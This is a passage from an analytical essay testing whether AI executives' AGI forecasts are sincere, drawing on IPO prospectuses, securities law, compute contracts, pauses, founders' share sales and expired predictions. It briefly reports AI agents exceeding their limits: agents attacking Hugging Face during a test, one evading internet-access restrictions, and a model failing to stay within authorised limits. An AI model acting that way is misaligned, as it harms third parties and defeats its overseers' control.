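The contrast between optimism for shareholders and doubt for employees seems to fit the incentive explanation, but the two remarks came a year apart, and one was about superintelligence while the other was about agents. The remark to employees was also hardly private, because the head of a company with tens of thousands of employees knows that anything he tells them is likely to reach the press.

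Zuckerberg's remark is some evidence that his earlier forecast was too optimistic. Its wording is also slight evidence that he had believed the forecast, since someone who had only pretended to expect rapid progress would have had no reason to be disappointed.

The nonprofit METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. It also read the public and private versions of an August risk report. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

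When Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, its internal evidence of rapid progress was stronger than the evidence it had published. A company that was exaggerating would have made its public evidence look stronger than its internal evidence.

Anthropic may have been deliberately modest in August, or it may not have known how fast it was moving, since part of METR's data came from the two months after the report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He also defended Anthropic's decision to redact what was driving the acceleration, because publishing it would show rivals how to speed up their own research. A company with trade secrets has a reason to understate its progress, which conflicts with the wish to impress investors.

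METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Its finding covers the pace of research over some months and doesn't include a date for AGI. The finding is the most direct evidence available on the narrower question of whether Anthropic's leaders know their progress is slower than they claim, and it suggests they aren't exaggerating.

### What a company risks by putting a forecast in an S-1

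An S-1 describes a company's business, accounts, managers and risks. Its main part is the prospectus, which investors receive before they buy. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator, review drafts and ask for changes, but the SEC doesn't vouch for the result. The cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that claiming otherwise is a crime.

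Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over an S-1 that contained a false statement about something important or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The executives who sign the document and the company's directors can also be liable, but unlike the company, they have a defence if they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

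Example:

Suppose an investor buys Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83, and the price falls to $50 when a statement about AGI in the prospectus is revealed to be false. She could claim $33 a share.

If buyers of all 980 million shares made the same claim, Anthropic could owe about $32 billion, unless it proved that something else had caused the fall.

By contrast, investors who sue over a podcast remark under the main anti-fraud rule generally have to prove that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

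Since 1995, US law has also protected many forward-looking statements, such as sales forecasts, from lawsuits by investors. Congress excluded initial public offerings. Companies going public have to rely on a weaker doctrine that judges developed, which treats a forecast as less likely to mislead if it comes with specific warnings. So when Musk forecast superhuman AI in September 2026, after SpaceX had listed, he took less legal risk than SpaceX would have by printing the same forecast in its prospectus.

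The Supreme Court's 2015 Omnicare decision makes the S-1 a better test of sincerity than it first appears. The court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can be liable if the speaker didn't hold the opinion, or if the company left out facts that undermined the basis for it. A leader who believes AGI will arrive in 2028 could therefore print that date with much less legal risk than one who made it up. But he might still have to prove his sincerity in court, with opposing lawyers reading his emails, so most lawyers would advise him to leave the date out.

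#### The quiet period

Rules on publicity also affect what executives say elsewhere. Before a company publicly files its S-1, it may not offer its shares to the general public, and the SEC may treat publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. After filing, the company can promote the sale in person, but written offers must be made through the prospectus or meet extra conditions. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's listing. Google had to add the interview to its prospectus, where the law on false statements applied to it.

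A company may continue to release ordinary factual information about its business, but if it has never sold shares to the public, this exemption doesn't cover forecasts.

Anthropic announced its plans on 1 June 2026 in a notice of two short paragraphs that cited the rule permitting it and did not mention AI. When a columnist asked about the published S-1 in October, the company declined to comment, citing quiet-period rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

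Anthropic's leaders and employees kept talking, however. Three days after the June notice, Jack Clark and a colleague published an account of how far AI was already building AI and urged an industry-wide pause, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei's essay calling for slower development appeared on 12 September, 44 days before the public filing. Communications that don't mention the share sale have special protection if they come more than 30 days before the filing, so lawyers may have influenced the essay's date. Also in September, Anthropic's alignment science lead agreed with Jacob Coxon the day after Coxon resigned, according to The State of AI.

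These rules weaken any comparison between interviews given before and during a share sale. Amodei softened his forecast of job losses in the same month that Anthropic submitted its draft S-1. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been following his lawyers' advice.

### Anthropic's prospectus

In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei called himself "one of the most bullish about AI capabilities improving very fast", and said he had wanted to say so more forcefully and publicly as more powerful systems got closer. If he was only performing, one would expect the S-1 to be more cautious.

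Anthropic did become more cautious about dates. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Clark saw an over 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Anthropic discusses the same possibility in its filing, but the passages that news outlets have quoted don't include a year or a probability. The company told investors that it didn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build successive generations of models with no meaningful human oversight, if and when that became technically possible.

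Anthropic's most specific statement about timing seems to be in an amendment from 2 November, which Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes in Spanish. The company said it might be about to reach the point its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations of future models, not current ones. It also warned that its measurements lag, so it might notice a large acceleration only after the fact.

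This is a claim about rapid progress in the near future, though not a forecast of AGI. Anthropic made it where a false statement could cost the company billions of dollars, so including it would have been foolish if Anthropic privately thought its research was slowing down.

Anthropic may have had a less flattering reason for the amendment, which was to avoid lawsuits. It probably knew roughly what METR would report three days later, and investors can sue over important omissions as well as false statements, so leaving out the acceleration could have exposed it to legal action. Legal pressure can therefore push a company to say more about AI's progress.

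Some of the figures in the filing were also bolder than the ones Anthropic had used in public:

| Subject | In public | In the filing |
|---|---|---|
| AI that trains its successor | Over 60% likely by the end of 2028 (Clark, May 2026) | Possible, with no year given in the quoted passages |
| Code written by Claude | More than 80% (June 2026) | More than 90% in September |
| Growth in engineers' output of code | About 8 times as much per quarter as before 2025 (June 2026) | More than 45 times as much per day as in 2024, on average over July to September |
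| Danger to humanity | 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys it (Amodei) | "catastrophic or existential risks", with no probability given in the quoted passages |

The two output figures may not measure the same thing, and more code doesn't mean that research speeds up by the same factor. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, far less than a 45-fold increase. Still, someone exaggerating should have given smaller numbers in the filing than in a blog post because of the threat of lawsuits.

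#### Does Anthropic play down the danger?

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in thezvi that Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible and played down the danger "quite a lot". He complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most of the difficulty of controlling AI as an ordinary engineering matter, and understated its own willingness to pay for safety.

Mowshowitz calls the core business plan, AI that builds better AI, "closing the loop". He reports that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

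The columnist at the Los Angeles Times took almost the opposite view of the warnings, finding it remarkable how hard Anthropic worked to tell investors that humanity's future is at stake. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also described the risk disclosures as perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to go public.

They disagree largely because they are making different comparisons. Anthropic's prospectus is alarming compared with an ordinary one, but mild compared with the odds of catastrophe that Amodei has given publicly.

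Critics such as Marx argue that companies talk about disaster because it impresses investors. If so, Anthropic should have talked about it most in the document it wrote for investors. If Mowshowitz reads that document correctly, Anthropic talked about disaster less there, which suggests that the company or its lawyers thought the subject would put buyers off. The columnist's reading instead gives some support to the critics.

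The business plan is harder to explain as salesmanship, because Anthropic's leaders presented it in a prospectus, which exposed them to lawsuits. They told investors that the company's success depends on AI that builds AI, so they presumably think this is possible within a period that matters to shareholders. They may think so partly because they own so many shares, but a prospectus can't show whether that is true.

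### SpaceX's prospectus

Musk said in January 2026 that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of that year or in 2027. The glossary and summary of the prospectus SpaceX filed on 1 June do not define AGI or give a date for it.

A reluctance to mention ambitious technology doesn't explain this, because the glossary has entries for a lunar mass driver, which would launch payloads from the Moon without rockets, and for a "Kardashev Type II" civilisation, which uses all the energy of its star. SpaceX also named years for other plans, such as launching satellites for AI computing, which it expected to start as early as 2028.

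SpaceX warned investors that the timeline for its larger goals, such as adding 100 gigawatts of computing power in orbit every year, might be "difficult or impossible to determine". Wang (2026) reported for Reuters that an earlier version of the filing was far more cautious about space-based data centres and settlements on the Moon and Mars than Musk had recently been in public.

SpaceX also describes AI progress differently from Anthropic. In its summary, the company attributes success in AI mainly to cheap computing power and argues that the key constraints are chips, data centres and electricity. Its closest reference there to AI that builds AI is Macrohard, a project meant to create a "fully AI-operated software company".

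Musk therefore fits the description of a strategic speaker better than Amodei does. He predicts early dates for AGI in interviews and online, while SpaceX's summary for investors doesn't mention it. But SpaceX had owned xAI for only four months by then and earned most of its money from satellite internet, so a chief executive who believed those predictions could have signed the same summary.

Companies can also convey high expectations for AI without naming a year. SpaceX estimated the total market it could sell to at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI, with a warning that the estimate might be wrong. Its AI business, which includes the social network X, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. An investor who takes the market estimate literally will expect AI to do an enormous share of the world's work, though SpaceX has made no promise about when. Lawyers allowed this estimate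 even though they would strike out "AGI by 2027".

### Do lawyers' warnings reveal beliefs?

Lawyers write risk factors to cover every outcome, so a warning may be very weak evidence of what the chief executive thinks. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that long lists of risks are common. Wang notes that these lists shield companies from liability as well as inform investors.

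The length of the list of risks is therefore a poor guide to how much a company's leaders worry about AI. Boston 25 News counted 93 pages of risk factors among the 335 in Anthropic's filing, or 28%, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, or about 15%. Anthropic's leaders may worry more about AI than Musk does, or their lawyers may just have been more thorough.

The objection works equally well against critics who treat the absence of a date as a confession.

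Example:

A reader thinks a chief executive is equally likely to be sincere or strategic about AGI. She expects 85% of sincere executives and 95% of strategic ones to leave a date out of the S-1 on legal advice.

The chance that he is strategic rises only from 50% to 53% if there is no date, but falls to 25% if there is one.

Silence about AGI in a prospectus should barely change anyone's mind, while a definite claim about rapid progress should count for more.

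Specific statements are also harder to dismiss as routine. Any AI company's lawyers would warn that advanced AI might harm humanity, whether its leaders expected AGI in three years or thirty. But to state that Claude produced over 90% of Anthropic's code in September, they would need someone to have measured it. US courts have also allowed investors to sue companies, including Alphabet and Facebook, that allegedly described a risk as hypothetical when it had already happened. This may be why Anthropic specified that its estimate of a dramatic acceleration concerned future models.

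Mowshowitz calls S-1s mostly repetitious boilerplate but thinks "the parts that count still count". In those parts of its S-1, Anthropic describes current research in detail and claims that it may soon accelerate dramatically. These passages support Amodei's public account of how fast AI is improving, but they don't show that he is right to expect AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner by 2028.

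## Costly actions: pauses, spending and share sales

An action that loses money is better evidence of a leader's beliefs than a statement, because a leader who doesn't hold the belief has a reason to avoid the action. But the action is evidence that a leader expects AGI soon only if it would be unwise for someone who expected AGI later.

Example:

A founder might expect his shares to be worth $100 million when AGI arrives and to pay him nothing before then. At a discount rate of 15% a year, they are worth about $66 million to him today if he expects AGI in three years, and about $12 million if he expects it in 15.

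If the leader turns down an offer of $10 million, we learn nothing about his timeline, because he would refuse that amount whether or not he expected AGI soon. But he probably does expect AGI soon if he turns down $30 million.

Like the refusal of $10 million, many costly actions are weak evidence of when someone expects AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his OpenAI shares is good evidence that he was sincere about the danger, but someone who expected AGI in 2045 could have made the same choice.

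### What Anthropic has promised to spend

AI companies' largest costly actions are their contracts for computing power. For Anthropic, news reports give totals from about $450 billion to over $1 trillion, mainly because they count different things:

- About $450 billion: cloud agreements lasting seven to ten years that Anthropic can't cancel, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report on a draft prospectus. The same draft put all future commitments at over $600 billion.
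- At least $518 billion: expected spending with six partners over a decade, from a draft described in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026).
- Up to $807 billion: an estimate by MarketWatch. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that it combines firm commitments with spending that may not happen.
- $895.4 billion: commitments through 2045, from the updated prospectus, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026).
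- $1.05 trillion to $1.08 trillion: all planned infrastructure spending, including deals that depend on later events, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* (2026).

The $518 billion is the easiest total to check. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom about $414 billion of it, or 80%, almost regardless of how much computing it uses. The rest consists of up to $84.5 billion for xAI, which Anthropic can largely cancel with 90 days' notice, and over $20 billion for the chip maker AMD.

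The payments due soon are the most useful figures for judging what Anthropic's leaders believe. UNN reports that, as of 30 September 2026, the company needed $70.7 billion for the next 12 months and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

Those payments would be reckless if Anthropic stopped growing. At its third-quarter pace of about $67 billion a year, it would take in about $285 billion by the end of 2030. In the first half of 2026, it spent about 55 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue. Its revenue would have to grow by about 54% a year for it to pay $451.6 billion without exceeding that share.

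Growth of 54% a year is close to the 50% that would justify the offer price without AGI, on the assumptions used earlier. A director who expected AI to remain a very good office tool until 2045 could therefore vote for these contracts. The contracts are strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders don't privately think the technology has stalled, but weak evidence about when they expect AGI.

The leaders also don't bear the whole risk. UA.News reports that Broadcom has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion, if Anthropic fails to pay for some of the chips it is leasing. Anthropic may also pay Broadcom with up to $42 billion in notes that can convert into shares, which would shift some of the cost to other shareholders. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its founders would lose their remaining shares but wouldn't have to pay its suppliers themselves.

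### Why Amodei didn't buy more

In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if he expected AGI so soon. Amodei had just said he had a "50/50" hunch that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to two years, or perhaps three. He was 95% to 99% sure it would arrive within ten.

He answered that Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing tenfold each year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so he had to order computing for 2027 long before he knew what he could sell. He said nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if he ordered $1 trillion of computing a year and revenue came to only $800 billion. The company would also go bankrupt if it bought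 computing for a country of geniuses in mid-2027 and they arrived a year late.

A chief executive who buys computing power on the assumption that AGI will arrive a year earlier than it does may destroy his company. AI leaders therefore have an incentive not to predict AGI too soon, at least in their private planning.

Example:

A company worth $400 billion can buy enough computing power for AGI next year. It will be worth $600 billion if AGI arrives on time and will go bankrupt if AGI is late.

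The company would gain $200 billion if AGI arrives next year and lose $400 billion if it doesn't, so the company should buy only if the chance of AGI next year is above two-thirds. A chief executive who puts that chance at 50% should refuse.

Cautious buying therefore doesn't show that Amodei's public date was insincere. Patel objected that Anthropic's plans would also make sense for someone who thought AI was ten years from generating trillions of dollars in value. Amodei replied that he was much surer about the technology than about how quickly customers would pay for it. He said revenue might reach the trillions a year or two after the arrival of what he calls a "country of geniuses", or possibly five years after.

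That distinction is reasonable, since a company with very capable AI still needs time to run clinical trials or persuade a bank to become a customer. But it makes his spending a poor test of his beliefs, because he can spend for a slow market while predicting fast technical progress. He also made a prediction that others can check, saying it was hard for him to see how AI revenue would fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

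Amodei also estimated that the whole industry might run about 300 gigawatts of computing in 2029. At his estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, which he said matched his forecast. But he said some of his competitors didn't seem to understand the risks they were taking, so their spending is a poor guide to his beliefs.

Anthropic's sales soon made his caution look excessive. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes the company as saying that customers consistently wanted more computing than it had. Anthropic had signed contracts worth $517 billion in the 11 months to August, so it was buying heavily around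 the time of the interview.

The risk of bankruptcy may not remove wishful thinking. In Mayraz's experiment, larger rewards for accuracy didn't reduce it. But a spending plan also has to satisfy directors and lenders, some of whom may not share the chief executive's hopes.

### OpenAI's pauses and delayed listing

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 after losing control of its own AI agents. In July its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused more training after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that hadn't reliably stayed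 within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The safety incidents are enough to explain all of these decisions. A company whose software has broken into another company's systems faces lawsuits, angry customers and possible new laws, so it has good reason to stop and fix the problem whether its leaders expect AGI in 2027 or 2060.

A pause doesn't clearly show when a leader expects AGI. Two weeks is about 4% of the time left for someone who expects it in a year, but only 0.3% for someone who expects it in 15 years. A leader who thought AGI was close and wanted to build it first would therefore lose more by pausing than a sceptic would, but if that leader feared AGI instead, they would have the strongest reason to pause.

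Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 looks like a larger sacrifice. He said it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public "given everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions that weren't obviously in its shareholders' interest.

The delay probably cost OpenAI little, however. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) gives the background:

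- In March, OpenAI raised $122 billion privately.
- In June, when it submitted a confidential S-1, it said that a listing "may be a while".
- In August, its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date.

The New York Times had also reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay. SpaceX's shares had just jumped and then fallen sharply, and Ma describes choppy markets. OpenAI therefore already had ordinary financial reasons to wait, months before Altman cited safety.

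Waiting is also compatible with his August forecast that OpenAI would have AGI by the end of 2026. If he believed it, he could expect to sell shares at a much higher price in 2027. But he would also want to wait if he doubted the forecast and thought the attack on Hugging Face had frightened investors.

In the same interview, Altman called it unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade". Anyone who takes such a risk seriously must think extremely powerful AI could exist by 2030. The remark is therefore more informative about his timeline than the delayed listing, but he gave up almost nothing by making it.

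### Amodei's request for an extra year or two

On 12 September, the day Altman's interview came out, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face, and AI having begun to help build its own successors, which could make progress much faster.

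Unlike OpenAI's pauses, his request depends on a timeline. He wanted "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". That makes sense if critical levels are two or three years away, because the extra time might double what is available for safety research, but someone who expected them in 30 years would have little reason to ask.

But publishing an essay doesn't require much sacrifice. Shares in AI companies fell the following Monday, though Anthropic had no listed shares at the time. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, didn't think investors would necessarily object. He told CNBC that the companies were not offering to give up their listings, stop buying computing power or stop training models, Randall reports.

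Amodei was mainly asking for companies to slow down together, which would hurt Anthropic much less than slowing down alone. Anthropic could lose its customers if it stopped improving its models while OpenAI continued, but if both slowed down, it could keep its position and spend less. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or 36% of its revenue. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, so an agreement that preserved their lead could suit both.

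Anthropic promised, without waiting for other companies, to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. This could embarrass Anthropic if the evaluators found something wrong, so it is better evidence of sincere concern than the essay. But a company that expected AGI in 2045 could also want outsiders to check its safety work, particularly after agents had started hacking other companies.

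On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing AI systems, whatever the business pressure, Hindustan Times reports. In a second essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. thezvi adds that in other cases Anthropic had little choice, and that its motives are hard to judge.

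A long pause that Anthropic began alone, without a recent incident, would reveal much more about when its leaders expect AGI. The company would lose customers to its rivals in exchange for extra time, which makes most sense if its leaders think AGI is close.

### The founders' share sales

UNN reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders sold about 3.4 million shares at the company's listing for roughly $280 million, more than the $250 million they had planned.

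The founders' share sales in 2026 are weak evidence that they doubted AGI would arrive by 2028. Each founder sold only about 1.4% of their holding, and a person with nearly all their wealth in one company has a good reason to sell some of it whenever they expect AGI to arrive.

Example:

A founder's entire wealth is $20 billion of shares in one company. He thinks there is a 50% chance that the shares will triple in value when AGI arrives, and a 50% chance that a rival will build it first and make them worthless.

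Suppose an AI leader's wealth is all in his company's shares, which are equally likely to triple in value or become worthless. If he keeps them all, he will gain 50% on average, but half the time he will be left with nothing. If halving his wealth would hurt him as much as doubling it would please him, he should sell 75% of his shares, even though he expects them to rise on average.

Anthropic's founders sold far less than that, which could suggest great confidence, but they also had other reasons to keep their shares. A large sale would alarm investors and reduce the value of the founders' remaining shares. Founders also commonly agree not to sell more for several months after a listing. If they honour their charitable pledges, they will give away most of the money at risk, and $280 million is about 7% of what a founder with $20 billion would keep.

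Even if a founder could sell his shares, keeping them would show confidence in Anthropic, but not necessarily in early AGI. He might expect AGI in 2040 and still think the company's revenue would double next year. Selling half of his shares a few months before the date he had publicly predicted for AGI would be stronger evidence of when he really expected it.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

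In *Las advertencias interesadas de las empresas de IA*, Brian Judge, who directs research on finance and democracy at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that AI companies can profit from warning about their own products. He says that a company preparing to go public has to persuade shareholders that its market is enormous and lenders that it can contain its spending. The claim that AI will replace workers appeals to shareholders because it lets the company compete for the money that businesses spend on wages. The claim that AI could destroy humanity helps with lenders because it gives the company a respectable reason to spend less on training.

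Judge thinks the companies would then never have to admit that better models might not earn back their cost. Warnings could also persuade the US government to restrict cheaper Chinese models. He says these models handle about 42% of requests on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models. He finds the timing of Amodei's essay revealing because the companies had long rejected calls for a pause.

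Judge doesn't claim that the warnings are insincere, and on this account an executive can believe a warning and still profit from it. Notes from the Circus' *The Doomsday Moat* makes a similar argument from history, noting that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom warned about AI long before today's companies had valuations to defend, and that the industry later found their ideas useful.

So far, Anthropic's spending doesn't fit Judge's theory very well. On 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's essay, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced they would finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic to lease. The company was still expanding its computing supply while calling for slower progress. It would also struggle to save money quickly through a slowdown, because it must pay for most of its contracted computing even if it trains fewer models. Judge could answer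 that Anthropic will need the excuse later, when deciding whether to sign new contracts.

The usual reply to the charge that warnings of extinction are marketing is that most large technology companies have dismissed the danger. In 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called fears of an AI overlord overhyped. Nadella told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and Huang said that year that he had never worried about the technology. If such warnings were good for share prices, these executives had an easy way to raise their companies' share prices and didn't use it.

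This reply is effective against the claim that the whole industry invented the danger, but weaker against Judge's argument. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia already earned large profits from other products, so they did not need to justify losses. The executives who warned most loudly ran specialised AI companies, whose investors were paying for very powerful AI.

Altman's record is harder to explain as marketing, because he toned down his warnings when OpenAI needed investors. He gave his starkest warning before the company existed. In November 2023, when it needed billions of dollars from investors, he said he didn't think that humans would all go extinct. An essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction.

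Warnings also give governments a reason to regulate, and AI companies have often fought regulation. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety rules on the largest models. In September 2026, Amodei's warning didn't make strict rules in Washington more likely. Trump rejected the slowdown, and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. Amodei couldn't have been sure of that response when he published the essay, so he still took some risk.

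Under the more demanding test Judge proposes, a company that says its products are dangerous enough to justify a slowdown or shutting out competitors should submit them to independent regulators. He criticises Anthropic for refusing to let Britain's AI Security Institute examine its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Embedded evaluators would meet part of his demand, but Anthropic volunteered to admit them, whereas a regulator could require access even if the company objected.

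## Predictions that have come due, in AI and other industries

If money makes AI leaders predict early dates, those dates should keep passing before the predicted event happens. Unbiased forecasters also miss, but sometimes too early and sometimes too late. If a forecaster gives her true median ten times and her errors are unrelated to each other, there is about a 1% chance that nine or more of the dates will pass without the event.

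Nobody can fairly run this test on AGI dates yet, because only the earliest dates have expired.

Example:

In 2020, 100 people each predict a different year for AGI, from 2021 to 2120. AGI arrives in 2060.

By the end of 2026, six of the 100 have turned out to be wrong because they chose too early a year. But 60 chose a year after 2060, so the group's most common mistake was to expect AGI too late.

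Forecasts of milestones that AI has already reached are a fairer test, because they can be too early or too late. But a forecaster who is right about these milestones can still be wrong about AGI.

### Amodei's claim about code

Amodei made his best-known short-term prediction in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy think tank. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

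The first deadline was therefore September 2025, and the second, which he hedged with "may", was March 2026. He didn't say whose code he meant.

If he meant all the code in the world, he was almost certainly wrong. That autumn, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put to use. A chatbot's estimate from assorted surveys is weak evidence, but no more reliable figure came close to 90%.

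In October 2025 Amodei defended the prediction by narrowing it. He said it had come true within Anthropic and at a number of other companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* (2025). Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, accepted the narrower reading for the sake of argument in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), but concluded that AI wasn't writing 90% of the code even at Anthropic.

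Anthropic's later figures support Redwood. Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and more than 90% in September. If the May share was below 90%, Anthropic reached Amodei's figure 14 to 18 months after he spoke, rather than in the three to six months he predicted.

Staff remarks made the prediction look more successful than that. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, said in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code came from AI. Anthropic's published figure for May 2026 was lower. Cherny may have been counting code that AI drafted and people then edited, but anyone who relied on his remark would have concluded that Amodei's second deadline had been met early.

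Some sceptics were more impressed than they had expected to be. The technology blog Daring Fireball saved the prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that although Amodei wasn't exactly right, his main fault was making the matter sound too simple. Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025, so Amodei had foreseen an enormous change but got its date wrong by about a year.

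Amodei also made lesser-known predictions at the same event. He said Anthropic's models might reach the company's third safety level that year, the level for systems that could help an untrained person make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic did apply that level in 2025. Anthropic itself decides when a model has reached the level, so this success is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, but anyone judging him only by his famous misses would overlook it.

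He also said he was 70% to 80% confident that models as intelligent as Nobel prizewinners across many fields would arrive in two to four years. That forecast comes due between March 2027 and March 2029. If it fails, that alone won't show bias, because even a well-calibrated forecaster is wrong about a quarter of the time on predictions made with 75% confidence.

### Musk's expired dates

The dates in two of Musk's AGI predictions have passed. He made one in July 2020 and the other in 2024, when he wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year".

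*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts about that year, grades the second claim "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge. A system can win a mathematics contest and still fail at something a child finds easy, so a determined defender could argue that AI was already smarter than any one person in 2025. Musk would have trouble making that argument, because in January 2026 he was still predicting that AI would reach that point.

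The same collection includes a failed prediction by Victor Taelin, a much less famous founder. He offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025, defining AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could. It didn't. The offer suggests that he believed his prediction, but the date was still too early, even though the project was his own.

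### The AI 2027 scenario

The *AI 2027* scenario contains dozens of claims specific enough to check, and its writers have much less at stake than a chief executive.

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 from the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the measurable parts of AI progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, a change that the scenario placed 13 months away would take about 20 months.

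The average hides large differences:

- Coding test: The scenario had AI's score on a set of real software problems rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, so AI made about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- Revenue: The leading company's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario.
- Valuation: OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario's leading company.
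- Length of tasks: AI was almost exactly on pace by one of the group's trend lines, but at 66% of the pace by the line it had originally published, which contained an error.

Forecasters who grade themselves can choose a flattering method. Averaging the individual predictions would have given the group 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. The group preferred a lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and it considered those less informative.

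In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace, and used 75% for its own calculations. Progress probably did speed up, but the group had also dropped old predictions from the comparison, including those about test scores in mid-2025, so the poor result on the coding test no longer lowered the estimate. The group also listed clear misses, such as the scenario's claim that China would have merged its leading AI projects by mid-2026.

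The shortfall exaggerates the writers' forecasting error, because by the time they published the scenario, they expected slower progress than it described. On the podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026), Eli Lifland said that the scenario's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

### Researchers and professional forecasters

Surveyed researchers have tended to make the opposite mistake, predicting progress too late. In 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python programs in about 2027. A year later they said 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI may have been able to do it in 2023 and certainly could by 2024.

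The survey's wording makes the 2022 answer look worse. Grace and colleagues asked when one of the best-funded laboratories could build such a system within a year if it chose to. That condition is met before the system exists, so the researchers they surveyed gave a late date for an easier condition.

Researchers have not always leaned towards late dates, though. Of the 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and the later surveys, they moved their forecasts for 15 to a later year, evidently because they decided their 2016 forecasts had been too early.

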